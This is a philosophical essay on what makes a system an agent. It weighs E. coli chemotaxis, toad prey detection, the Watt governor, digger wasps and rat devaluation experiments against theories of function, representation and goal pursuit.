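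A slower process then cancels this effect. The enzyme CheR adds small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, and the enzyme CheB removes them. CheB works well only when CheA supplies it with phosphate, so while CheA is off, methyl groups build up on the receptors and push them back toward the state that turns CheA on. The cell returns to its normal rate of tumbling even though the attractant is still there. Because the methyl groups lag behind the concentration, they are a record of the last few seconds. Segall, Block and Berg found that mutants without CheR and CheB still respond to the past second but do not compare it with the seconds before.

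A thermostat compares the temperature with a fixed setting, while E. coli has no setting for food and compares present conditions with those of its recent past. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) use roughly this sort of difference to sort systems into three classes. A Class I system has no memory and only reacts to its input, a Class II system has internal states but follows a fixed rule, and a Class III system changes its rule as a result of what it does. They argue that only Class III systems can be agents.

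E. coli is hard to place in this scheme. The cell is Class II if we describe its methyl groups as an internal state that operates under a fixed rule, and Class III if we describe them as a change in the rule by which its receptors respond. Thermostats are also hard to place. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, but "bang-bang" is an engineer's term for on/off control. As with Flint's optimising systems, the classification seems to depend on how we describe the system.

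### An attractant that is no use

In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler tested whether bacteria swim toward chemicals because the chemicals benefit them. He used substances that resemble E. coli's normal attractants but that the cells cannot break down for energy or material. The bacteria swam toward them anyway. Mutants that could no longer break down a normal attractant also swam toward it. In later experiments, cells swam toward α-methylaspartate, a close relative of the amino acid aspartate that they can barely use, if at all. The receptors evidently respond to the molecule itself rather than to any benefit it brings the cell.

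When a bacterium swims toward α-methylaspartate, every step of the chemistry happens as it always does. Whether the bacterium has made a mistake depends on the standard. It has succeeded if the standard is to reach whatever binds to the receptor, but failed if the standard is to reach food. The laws of physics don't determine which standard is right, since the molecules followed them throughout. With the thermostat, we could appeal to what the owner wanted, but a bacterium in the gut has no owner. So either the standard has some other source, or calling this a mistake is only our way of speaking.

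### Teleonomy

For much of the twentieth century, biologists were wary of saying that organisms do things to achieve ends. Colin Pittendrigh made fun of this in a 1958 essay, writing that his colleagues would say a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore *to* lay its eggs. He thought we could describe the turtle as directed at an end without treating that end as a cause, and he suggested the word "teleonomic" for such descriptions.

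In a 1974 essay, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr narrowed the term "teleonomic" to processes that owe their direction to a program, by which he meant coded or prearranged information that controls the process. E. coli's program is in its DNA, which specifies proteins such as the receptors and CheA. Mayr used "teleomatic" for processes that reach an end merely by physical law, such as the fall of a stone or the cooling of a hot iron.

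This distinction handles the stone and the ball in the bowl. But Mayr deliberately defined "program" so broadly that the weight inside a loaded die counts as one, because a cheat put it there to make a certain number come up. An accidental air bubble could unbalance a die in the same way, and presumably the bubble is not a program. If so, the two dice differ only in how they became unbalanced, so Mayr's distinction depends on an object's history as well as on what is inside it.

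The molecular biologist Jacques Monod thought purpose posed an apparent contradiction for biology. As Bourrat and Barron (2026) recount in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, he held that science must assume the universe has no plan or intention, but also that organisms plainly have purposes. His solution, in *Chance and Necessity* (1970), was that faithful copying comes before purpose, and that a process with no purpose produces purposeful structures. Organisms copy their DNA almost exactly, chance introduces occasional errors, and selection keeps the errors that help organisms survive and reproduce.

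Bourrat and Barron point out that many biologists now use "teleonomy" in a more cautious sense, to mean behaving *as if* one had a goal. An instrumentalist can call E. coli teleonomic in that sense. Monod's solution fits better with realism, because a history of selection is a fact about the bacterium.

### What a trait is for

Several philosophers have tried to derive norms from this kind of history. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is to do Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so pumping is the function. In 1984 Ruth Millikan tied functions more explicitly to ancestry. On her account, a trait's function is whatever its ancestors did that explains why organisms still have it. A trait can therefore have a function it rarely performs. For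 example, the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, even though most sperm never do.

E. coli has aspartate receptors because ancestors with such receptors found more food, so on this account the receptors are for finding food. A cell that follows α-methylaspartate fails by this standard, even though every part of it works normally. Some insects that breed in water fail in the same way when they lay eggs on car bonnets, apparently because the shine resembles the surface of a pond.

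It also gives Dretske's side an answer to Dennett, who asked in effect why selection should confer real purposes if designers do not. A designer wires up a thermostat because of what she wants, whereas selection preserved E. coli's receptors because of what they did for the bacterium's own ancestors, without anyone wanting anything. The standard therefore concerns the survival and reproduction of the bacterium's line, not the comfort of some other creature. This is a real difference, although Dennett could reply that the interests of a bacterium's ancestors are not quite the bacterium's own.

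Wright's definition is too broad. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a laboratory hose that leaks gas, which knocks out the scientist before he can mend the leak. The leak is still there because it releases gas, so on Wright's definition releasing gas is its function. Millikan can avoid this result because leaks do not descend from earlier leaks.

Mark Bedau's example of clay crystals is harder to dismiss. Suppose crystals of a certain shape tend to dam streams. The clay then dries out, and the wind carries the dust to other streams, where it seeds more crystals of the same shape. Such shapes would spread by something very like natural selection, but it seems odd to say that anything goes well or badly for a crystal. One could insist that the crystals have functions in the same minimal sense that receptors do, but selection alone does not seem to provide a norm.

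### A bacterium with no ancestors

In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact physical duplicate of him. Suppose, similarly, that molecules in a pond fall together by chance into a perfect copy of an E. coli cell, with the same receptors, enzymes and number of methyl groups. The copy swims up a gradient of aspartate, feeds and divides.

If traits get their functions from their ancestry, this cell's receptors have no function. The cell isn't supposed to do anything, so it doesn't fail when it follows α-methylaspartate, although the physically identical ordinary cell next to it does fail. Some of the duplicate's distant descendants would have receptors with a function, because selection would have had time to preserve them, but measuring any one cell would not reveal the change.

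Millikan accepts this sort of consequence. She offers an account of what functions actually are, just as chemistry gives an account of what water is, and she doesn't think intuitions about bizarre accidents should overturn it. This seems a fair defence of a theory of functions, since biologists never have to explain a kidney that has no evolutionary history.

It is less convincing as part of a theory of agency. The duplicate does everything that made us suspect that E. coli might be an agent, and we can predict its behavior equally well by saying that it is trying to reach food. A realist may reply that some genuine features depend on history. A forged banknote isn't genuine, even if it is physically identical to one that is. But being genuine doesn't help explain how a banknote moves, whereas we wanted agency to help explain how the bacterium moves. The explanation of the duplicate's swimming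 must lie in features it has now.

### A candle flame

The main alternative derives the norm from the cell's need to keep itself going. A living cell's parts constantly break down, and it survives only by rebuilding them with material and energy from outside. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde took this approach in 2009 and proposed three conditions for agency. As *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell* summarises them, an agent is clearly distinct from its surroundings (individuality), is the source of its activity (interactional asymmetry), and acts according to its own norms or goals (normativity).

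E. coli appears to meet all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, it powers its own motors and changes how they turn, and its swimming brings it the food it needs to keep from falling apart. The chance duplicate meets them too, because none of the conditions depends on ancestry.

A candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat melts the wax and turns it to vapour, which burns and produces more heat. The hot gas rises and draws in fresh air. The flame has a boundary of sorts where the burning stops, but it doesn't build a membrane, and the candle maker supplied the wick and wax. So perhaps it partly meets the first condition.

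The flame does much worse on the second condition, at least if being the source of an activity includes regulating it. It draws in air, but it has no separate means of changing how it does so. When E. coli heads away from food, its receptors change the behaviour of its motors, whereas a flame running low on wax just shrinks. The flame also fails the third condition, because nothing regulates its activity to prevent it from burning out, even though burning out is its end. The philosopher Mark Bickhard makes a similar distinction. On his view, a flame maintains itself, but a bacterium also switches between activities to keep maintaining itself when conditions change.

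A forest fire is a slightly harder case, since it spreads toward fresh fuel and its sparks start new fires. But it spreads wherever there is something to burn, and it too has no means of acting differently when it is dying down.

Adler's experiment creates a difficulty for this account, which seems to require that an agent regulate its behaviour by its own norm. For E. coli, that norm is to stay alive. But the aspartate receptors don't measure whether the cell is meeting it. A mutant could starve while its receptors kept it in a cloud of attractant that it couldn't digest.

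E. coli does have a receptor, the protein Aer, that comes closer. According to the University of Utah overview, Aer guides the cell's movement in relation to oxygen by monitoring changes in the electron transport chain, the series of reactions that supplies much of the cell's energy. The cell's own condition therefore affects where it goes. If agency requires this kind of self-monitoring, E. coli is a better example of an agent when it responds to oxygen than when it responds to aspartate. This is odd but not absurd, since a system's behaviors need not all show the same degree of agency.

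The historical and self-maintenance accounts can also conflict when applied to real animals. Males of *Antechinus*, a small marsupial, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop anaemia, heavy parasite loads and internal bleeding, and die shortly afterwards. They live longer if experimenters keep them away from females. The behaviour counts as a success on the historical account because selection has favoured it, but as a failure on the self-maintenance account because it shortens the males' lives. Defenders of the self-maintenance account can add reproduction to their standard, but they based that standard on each organism's need to keep itself going, and reproduction doesn't obviously help with that.

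*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) argues that self-stabilisation is too weak a condition for agency. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour, and what matters is where the norms come from. On this account, a system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures that make its own processes possible, and goal-directed if its activity favours its own viability. It becomes an agent only when it also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures. E. coli compares the current concentration only with past ones. But in a smooth gradient, a concentration that has just risen will probably go on rising, so one could call the comparison a very crude forecast. López-Díaz and Gershenson would rather give each system a profile on several measures than a yes or no, which seems sensible for cases like this.

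The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a much more general idea, the free energy principle, which treats anything that persists as if it were inferring the state of its surroundings. Such a thing has a "Markov blanket", a set of boundary states through which its inside and outside influence each other. To persist, it must mostly avoid boundary states that would be unusual for it. The surprise of a sensory state s is −log p(s), and free energy is this surprise plus a measure of how far the guess encoded by the internal states differs from the correct inference about the outside. The second term is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise, and a system that reduces free energy behaves as if it were improving its guesses and acting to make them come true. Bruineberg and colleagues (2022) object that a Markov blanket is originally a feature of a statistical model, and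 that finding one in a model doesn't show that the modelled thing has a real boundary or infers anything. López-Díaz and Gershenson similarly note that pendulums, power grids and candles may all be describable this way. Biehl adds that Friston's formulation makes it hard to identify which thing is which after two of them collide. The principle may be useful for modelling E. coli, but we can't use it to explain how E. coli differs from a flame.

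### The dispute over "biological agency"

Some researchers want to make agency a basic concept of biology. Rosslenbroich and colleagues argue in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (2024) that all organisms have it, and that biologists lost sight of this as mechanistic thinking spread from the seventeenth century onward. Other supporters say agency explains things that genes and selection do not, such as the origin of new traits.

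The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two reasons for talking this way. Some people think that organisms really are agents, and that this is what makes them special. Others think only that treating organisms as if they were agents helps us understand how their behaviour evolved. For example, we might say that a female rat kills a malformed pup because she knows it won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on it, without supposing that she reasons like this. The first claim can't rest on a history of selection, because it is about what organisms do now. As Okasha notes, it would hold even if someone had made them in a laboratory.

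Okasha doubts that any standard notion of agency supports the first claim. He assumes everyone agrees that a bacterium doesn't swim toward oxygen because it *believes* oxygen is there, so the philosophers' notion of intentional action is too demanding. AI textbooks define an agent as a system that senses its surroundings and responds flexibly. That includes nearly all organisms, but also individual cells in our bodies and the immune system, so it doesn't show what is special about whole organisms. He suggests that what's missing is autonomy.

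DiFrisco and Gawne are more hostile. In *Biological agency* (2025), they argue that the agency of organisms is "a concept without a research program". Their central argument is that when supporters say a yeast cell or a fern has goals, they can only mean that it has adaptations, which natural selection already explains, or that it has something like a mind, for which there is no evidence.

They argue that a goal can't be defined as a state that a system reliably reaches from many starting points. All multicellular organisms tend toward death, and gravity keeps most living things close to the ground, but neither is a goal. It also doesn't help to say that an organism "chooses" between behaviours. E. coli switches on the genes for digesting lactose when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. If that is a choice, they say, then heated fluids could also be said to choose when they switch between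 patterns of flow. And saying that a wound heals because the organism pursues healing doesn't help a biologist predict when wounds will fail to heal.

DiFrisco and Gawne also reject the idea that bacteria must have a little agency because human agency evolved gradually. Flight evolved gradually too, but it isn't useful to say that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly a little.

These are strong objections to the claim that agency explains what selection and mechanism cannot. They give much less reason to think that E. coli has no goals, since DiFrisco and Gawne accept that its behaviour is goal-directed in the sense of being an adaptation. Much of the remaining dispute is about the word "agency". DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that it is a psychological concept traditionally applied to human behaviour, and according to the magazine, he worries that extending it to all life implies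 a kind of hidden self-awareness. That risk is real, but writers can easily avoid it by saying that a bacterium is directed at food and is not aware of anything.

DiFrisco and Gawne go further and suggest that, without selection or a mind that represents the goal, there is no empirical basis for attributing goals. The chance duplicate seems to be a counterexample. If we moved the aspartate, added obstacles or stirred the water, the duplicate would keep heading for higher concentrations. We could learn from such experiments what it swims toward, but not whether swimming toward α-methylaspartate was a mistake. On that point DiFrisco and Gawne are right, unless self-maintenance can supply the standard for mistakes.

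In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that DiFrisco and Gawne have "tilted at a broad target", but he agrees that anyone who claimed that neither mechanisms nor selection could explain agency would need very good evidence. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* sets a demanding test for the concept's defenders. They should be able to say where agency fits among the causes that science recognises and show that some explanations need it. *E. coli* seems to pass the first part more easily than the second, because the account of CheA, CheY and the methyl groups explains each run and tumble without reference to food as a goal.

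Bourrat and Barron take a middle position. They ask whether a thing could keep itself going and reproduce if we took it out and put it somewhere else in its normal environment. A bacterium could, and so could a beehive, which beekeepers often move. A human gene could not, because the cell copies it only as part of a larger stretch of DNA, and a heart could not unless a surgeon reconnected it. Bourrat and Barron count the bacterium and the hive as candidates for having goals, and treat the gene and the heart as parts of something that might have them. They restrict the test to living things. Without that restriction, a forest fire would pass, because it would keep burning and spread if moved to another part of a dry forest.

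Bourrat and Barron treat the usefulness of goal language as a separate question from agency. It is often useful to say that a gene is trying to multiply or that the heart is for pumping blood, though neither passes their test. Such language can also mislead, as when biologists thought that worker bees existed to serve their queen and so missed how much the workers collectively control her. If Bourrat and Barron are right to separate the two questions, the usefulness of describing something by its goals can't be what makes it an agent. An instrumentalist would have to reply either that genes are agents too whenever it helps to think of them that way, or that goal language is useful for bacteria in some further way that it isn't for genes.

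## A toad snapping at prey: what it takes to represent something

A hungry common toad will turn toward a strip of black cardboard that moves lengthwise, and may snap at it. The cardboard is no more use to the toad than α-methylaspartate is to *E. coli*, but we are more inclined to say that the toad made a mistake, because it seems to have taken the cardboard for a worm. To mistake cardboard for a worm, the toad would need an internal state that represents what is in front of it, correctly or incorrectly. Biologists know enough about the toad's brain for us to ask whether it has such a state.

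### Worms and antiworms

The German neuroscientist Jörg-Peter Ewert has studied how toads recognise prey since the 1960s. In the experiments that Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978) analysed in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, black shapes circled each of 20 toads at a constant speed, against a white background and 7 centimetres from its eye. The simplest shape was a 2.5-millimetre square. The experimenters then made one side 2, 4, 8 or 10 times as long. A strip whose long side lay along the direction of movement was a "worm", and one whose long side lay across it was an "antiworm". A worm and an antiworm of the same size and speed differed only in their orientation relative to the direction of movement.

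The experimenters measured how many times a minute each toad turned toward the shape. A strip moving at 20 degrees per second covers 1,200 degrees in a minute, so a toad that follows it all the way round in turns of 40 degrees makes 30 turns. Within limits, toads turned more often as worms got longer. As antiworms got longer, the rate fell continuously. Ewert and his colleagues expressed the preference as

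D = (W − A) / (W + A),

where W and A are the rates for a worm and an antiworm of the same size. For example, a toad that turned 27 times a minute toward the worm and 3 times toward the antiworm would score 0.8.

The preference depends on the direction the strip moves relative to its length, not on whether the strip is horizontal or vertical. In *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, Ewert explains that a horizontal strip counts as a worm to the toad when it moves sideways and as an antiworm when it moves up or down. Toads make this distinction after metamorphosis even if they have never caught prey.

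### The cells behind the strike

The toad's eye sends signals to the optic tectum, in the midbrain, and to a neighbouring region called the pretectal thalamus. Ewert and colleagues compared the toads' turning with recordings from six classes of cells in the eye and these two regions. For worms of different lengths, the average response of every class correlated at 0.9 with the toads' turning. For antiworms, the correlation was 0.9 for the tectal cells called T5(2), 0.8 for one class of cells in the retina, and between 0.2 and 0.5 for the other four. These figures are rough because each is based on only five strip lengths. Even the T5(2) cells also responded to things other than worms.

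Recordings from freely moving toads are better evidence. Ewert describes a T5(2) cell that fired strongly when a worm strip appeared, shortly before the toad turned toward it. When the strip moved as an antiworm, such a cell fired once or twice and the toad stayed still. If the toad was inattentive, even the worm strip produced only weak firing and no hunting. Electrically stimulating the layer that contains these cells makes a toad behave as if prey were present.

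The pretectal thalamus normally inhibits the T5(2) cells when a shape extends across its direction of movement, as an antiworm does. After experimenters destroyed part of this brain region, the cells also responded strongly to antiworms, and the toads hunted anything that moved.

### A worm, food or a moving shape?

Ewert prefers to call the T5(2) cells prey detectors rather than worm detectors, because their firing measures how likely a shape is to fit the toad's category of prey. But he defines that category by what toads try to catch, so cardboard that moves the right way counts as prey. This definition is sensible for an experimenter, but we can't use it to decide whether a toad that snaps at cardboard has made a mistake.

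"Worm" is the easiest answer to reject, because beetles, woodlice and millipedes also fit the same shape and movement. It is harder to choose between "food" and "small, elongated thing moving lengthwise". The two usually go together where toads live, but the cardboard fits only the second description.

Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. T5(2) firing normally indicates both food and a certain kind of moving shape, so this doesn't yet settle which of these it represents. In his 1986 paper "Misrepresentation", Dretske discussed a similar problem involving bacteria that follow the Earth's magnetic field down to water with little oxygen. A magnet can lure them up to oxygen-rich water, which kills them. He thought it unclear whether their magnetic sensors had misrepresented anything, since the sensors had correctly indicated the direction of the local field.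 He argued that a system can misrepresent its surroundings in a definite way only if it has several ways of detecting the same thing or can learn new signs of it.

A toad repeatedly fed by hand learns to hunt large moving objects, including the hand. One could argue that the toad's state now stands for food, since that is what worms and the hand have in common, and that striking at cardboard is therefore an error. But Ewert suggests that this training works by weakening the inhibition from the pretectal thalamus. If so, the toad may just have become less selective, without having learned a new sign of food.

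Millikan looks at the mechanisms that use the state to turn the toad, snap and swallow. These helped the toad's ancestors survive only when there was something nutritious to catch, so the state stands for food at a certain place. As in her account of functions, past selection sets the standard. Striking at cardboard or at a poisonous worm is an error, even if the toad's eyes and brain are working perfectly.

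A worry about this view is that it can give a state a content that has little to do with what the animal can detect. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimus that acquire a liking for red and climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. The climb keeps them away from snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the liking spreads. On Millikan's account, the state that red produces in a kimu seems to stand for the absence of snorfs, although a kimu couldn't recognise a snorf.

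The philosopher Karen Neander, who made Ewert's toads her main example in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), held that a sensory state represents what the sensory system has the function of responding to. Selection kept the T5(2) cells because they helped toads eat, but they helped by responding to small, elongated things moving lengthwise, so that is what their firing represents. On this view, a healthy toad that strikes at cardboard has seen it correctly, though it gets no meal. But a toad with a damaged pretectal thalamus misrepresents an antiworm when its T5(2) cells fire strongly at it.

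I think Neander's account explains the experiments better. Neither the worm strip nor the antiworm strip contains food, so food can't explain why the toad treats them differently, but their shape and movement can. Millikan's account better explains why toads have this preference at all. Her defenders can also argue that an animal's representations should concern what matters to it.

Another experiment makes it even less clear what counts as an error. *Question of "head preference" in response to worm-like dummies during prey-capture* (1982) reports that toads snap at the front end of a black worm strip on a white background, but at the back end of a white one on a black background. Ewert notes that the toad usually snaps behind the white strip and misses. He adds that in both cases the toad may be aiming at a place where the background changes from light to dark. On Millikan's account, the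 toad is wrong about where the food is. Neander could agree that it has the location wrong only if the cells' function is to locate the front of a moving thing rather than a change in brightness. The experiments show what triggers the snap, but not which of these standards to judge it by.

Dennett would deny that there must be a definite answer. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*, he imagines an American drinks machine that accepts both quarters and a Panamanian coin of the same size and weight. In the United States, accepting the Panamanian coin is a mistake. If the owner moves the machine to Panama to collect those coins, accepting a quarter becomes the mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks the contents of animals' states are no more definite than this, even though natural selection takes the owner's place.

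### Ramsey's demand

People in these disputes assume that the toad has a representation and disagree about what it represents. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey argues that anyone who calls a state a representation should first explain how it works as one, and what calling it one adds to saying that one thing causes another. He calls this the job description challenge.

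Ramsey's example is the firing pin of a gun. The pin reliably moves and fires the gun when someone pulls the trigger, which is why it is in the gun. But we don't need to say that it represents the trigger being pulled, because its place in the chain of causes explains everything it does. Ramsey thinks that many of the "detectors" neuroscientists describe are like this. A worm strip excites cells in the retina, which affect the T5(2) cells, which help set off the strike, and it isn't obvious what we add by saying that the T5(2) cells stand for prey.

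A map is different, because a walker uses its similarity to the land to find a route. Ramsey accepts that an internal state can work like this, even in a simple machine. Suppose a toy car steers through a winding course by running a pin along a groove of the same shape. To explain why the car stays on the course, we must mention that the groove's shape matches it.

Dretske could reply that the T5(2) cells are connected to the muscles that turn the toad because of what the cells indicate. Ramsey accepts that this sort of fact can explain how a part came to be there, but he objects that the part may still work as a mere relay, as the firing pin does.

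The T5(2) cells do more than relay a signal, because they combine excitation with inhibition and their effect depends on the toad's attention and hunger. A toad may also snap at a spot where prey has just disappeared, which suggests that its brain briefly keeps a record of the prey. This makes it more natural to speak of representation, since the toad is acting on something that is no longer there. But a slow enough chain of causes would also continue briefly after its first cause had gone. I doubt these findings meet Ramsey's demand.

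### The Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995) that a system can control something very well without representing it. His example was the device James Watt used in the eighteenth century to keep a steam engine at a steady speed.

The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. If the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the arms swing outward. A linkage then partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. If it slows too much, the arms drop and the valve opens. Van Gelder contrasts this with an imaginary governor that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. He says the imaginary governor would represent the speed, but Watt's doesn't.

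If θ is the angle between an arm and the spindle, the arm moves according to

d²θ/dt² = Ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt),

where Ω is the spindle's speed, l is the arm's length, g is the acceleration due to gravity and r measures friction. At a constant speed, an arm that has swung outward settles where cos θ = g/(lΩ²). If the arm is 30 centimetres long, it settles at about 48 degrees when the spindle turns at 67 revolutions per minute, and at about 59 degrees when it turns at 76.

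Van Gelder argues that the angle doesn't represent the speed, because correlation isn't enough for representation, and this correlation is exact only when the engine is running steadily. The rest of the time, the angle and the speed continuously change each other. The equations describe this completely, and he thinks that talk of representation would only obscure it.

The philosopher William Bechtel objected in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, because the valve needs to open and close according to the speed and the angle makes it do so. Watt's device works only because the angle corresponds to the speed. The arms' delay in responding doesn't count against Bechtel's view. If the engine suddenly speeds up, the arms will briefly be at the angle for a lower speed, but he could say that they are misrepresenting the speed, which a representation is supposed to be able to do.

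I find Bechtel's reply reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use representation to distinguish agents from other systems. If the arms represent the engine's speed, then any ordinary feedback device represents something, and requiring representation rules out little more than the stone and the ball in the bowl. If they don't, we need to know what the toad has that the governor lacks.

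### Perception and primitive action

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge complains that writers such as Dretske and Millikan apply the word "representation" to states that merely register information. He thinks perception is the simplest kind of representation, and that it begins with constancies. A constancy is a capacity to keep track of the same feature of the world while its effects on the senses change.

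Size is a good example. A square 10 millimetres wide takes up about 6 degrees of a toad's view from 95 millimetres away, and about 23 degrees from 25 millimetres. Ewert reports that in freely moving toads, cells in the retina respond to this angle, while cells in the tectum respond to the object's real size. When drugs immobilised the toads, the tectal cells responded to the angle too. So the brain of an active toad somehow allows for distance. If toads relied on the angle alone, they might treat a beetle as prey from far away and as a threat from close up.

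By Burge's standard, then, the toad seems to perceive size. *E. coli* does not perceive food, because it registers chemicals at its surface and has no chemical process for determining what is further away. Watt's governor doesn't meet the standard either, because its arms respond to the spindle's speed without correcting for anything else.

But it is easy to build a simple device with something like a constancy. A kitchen scale that corrects for the effect of temperature on its spring gives the same reading for a bag of flour in a hot room and a cold one. Few people would say that it perceives weight. Burge agrees that not every correction of this kind is a perceptual constancy, and relies on the science of perception to identify those that are. This is a fair answer for toads, which that science studies, but it doesn't give us a simple test for any system whatever.

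Burge also separates practical success from accuracy. A toad that strikes at cardboard may accurately perceive the cardboard's size, shape and movement and still fail to feed itself. His view on this point is close to Neander's.

However, Burge doesn't think that agency requires perception or beliefs. In "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009), he argues that even a paramecium acts. This single-celled organism swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface. Burge counts the swimming as something the whole organism does, while its digestion only happens inside it. On his account, primitive action is coordinated behaviour by a whole organism that comes from the organism's own capacities and serves its needs.

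Much depends on how clearly we can separate what an organism does from what its parts do. This is fairly easy in a toad, since snapping involves the eyes, brain and muscles working together and a heartbeat doesn't. It is harder in a single cell such as a paramecium, which has no brain to coordinate its parts. Still, if a paramecium can act, agency doesn't require representation. Representation adds another way to fail, because a toad can be mistaken about what is in front of it, while a paramecium can only fail to get what it needs.

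### Modelling as the mark of agency

Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, keep the connection between agency and representation but require very little of the latter. They define an agent as a system that processes information, models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions with them. Sorting information into categories is enough for a minimal model. More complex agents have feedback between their models, draw on stored experience or simulate situations that have never occurred. Some theorems show that sufficiently capable agents must contain models, but they don't imply that everything containing a model is an agent.

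The toad qualifies easily, because it sorts moving shapes and hunts some of them. The thermostat and *E. coli* seem to qualify too. So does Watt's governor, since Barzegar and colleagues allow a system's body to do the modelling if its activity varies with what affects it. Ramsey would object that a firing pin also meets that condition.

The definition may also include electrons. Barzegar and colleagues say that an electron could sort its interactions by its position and its spin, a basic quantum property, and would then count as an agent, though they admit this is counterintuitive. They also say that a particle without parts can't be an agent, so the answer depends on whether we treat the electron as simple or as having these two aspects. Likewise, an atom is an agent when we regard it as a collection of particles, but not when we regard it as a single thing. They accept this dependence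 on perspective, which makes their view closer to instrumentalism than a definition in terms of physical modelling might suggest.

The definition may not even exclude the falling stone. It requires more than one degree of freedom (an independent way in which the system can vary), an internal structure for the information acquired, and some correlation between that information and what the system does next. If a stone chips on its first bounce, the ground has left a mark on it that affects its second bounce. The definition's proponents would presumably deny that a chip sorts anything into categories, but then they need to explain why an electron does.

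Their standard for success is also weak. It requires only that the system use its model in later interactions, so it doesn't explain what would count as an electron sorting something wrongly. If a representation must be able to be wrong, then the electron doesn't represent anything.

Barzegar and colleagues answer the charge that their account is too minimal by saying that we can add further requirements for higher levels of agency. However, they reject the physicist Carlo Rovelli's even wider view, on which any interacting physical system can be an agent, because they can't see what "agent" would then add to "interacting system". That is a good objection, but it also applies to their electron, because calling it an agent doesn't seem to tell us anything beyond the fact that its position and spin affect what it does next.

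## A digger wasp and a laboratory rat: routine and goal pursuit

A toad may represent the thing in front of it without representing what will happen if it snaps at it. People often act because of what they expect to happen. Someone goes to the kitchen because she expects to get water there, and would stay put if she knew the tap was broken. Perhaps an agent is a system that does things because of what it expects them to bring about. The digger wasp is philosophers' favourite example of an animal that only seems to do this.

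### Forty times over

A female *Sphex*, a kind of digger wasp, paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it on the threshold, goes in alone as if to check that everything is in order, then comes out and drags it inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is underground, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in alone again. In *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963), the engineer Dean Wooldridge reported that this once happened forty times in a row.

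Wooldridge compared the behaviour to subroutines stored in a computer. Dennett used the passage repeatedly from 1973 onward, at first to illustrate a mechanistic explanation that doesn't mention beliefs or desires. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent, and Dennett's *Elbow Room* (1984) used it to describe the fear that people are sphexish too, only less obviously. The story appealed to them because the intentional stance gives the wrong prediction. A wasp that wanted the cricket inside and knew the burrow was in order would just take it in. The rule "when the cricket is on the threshold, go in alone" gives the right prediction every time.

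But many wasps don't behave like this. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who moved one wasp's cricket forty times and published the result in 1879. Fabre also described another colony of the same species, where the wasps began taking the cricket straight in after a few trials. He dismissed them as a gifted minority. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham then tried the experiment on three days with a wasp of a related species, and each time she stopped making the extra visit after four to seven repetitions. Wooldridge's likely source, a popular biology book from 1931, mentions the Peckhams' wasp in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left her out.

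The most systematic test Keijzer found is Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to up to 15 different places around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for their prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly useful, because prey can easily get stuck if it is badly positioned when the wasp pulls it in. Walter Teschner had pointed out in 1959 that some digger wasps go inside to turn round, so for them the visit serves a purpose.

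Repetition is weak evidence of mindlessness, since a pilot may deliberately restart a checklist after every interruption. Breaking out of the loop doesn't show that a wasp expects anything either, because a response might simply weaken with repetition. Keijzer suggests that the story grips people partly because the experimenter seems to have complete control over the wasp. He cites a study in which moving shapes stopped looking alive to people who could start the display themselves. But control by someone else doesn't rule out goals, since an owner can make a dog come running for food forty times by rattling its bowl.

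Better evidence comes from another digger wasp, *Ammophila*, which looks after several nests at once. Around 1940, the Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends and his wife gave some wasps artificial nests and changed the number of caterpillars inside. A wasp that inspected a nest adjusted how many caterpillars she brought to it later that day, and even the next day. This behavior is much more flexible than we would expect from the forty repetitions. Still, a feedback rule with a memory could produce it without the wasp expecting her caterpillars to feed a larva. To find out whether an animal acts on an expected result, we would have to make that result worthless to the animal and see whether it stops.

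### Spoiling the food

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) describes experiments in which hungry rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received another food whatever they did. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but gave them no food.

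The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others. Both groups had experienced both foods and acquired an aversion, so illness in general can't explain the difference. Pressing the lever had also never delivered the food after it became unpleasant. To press less, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is now unpleasant.

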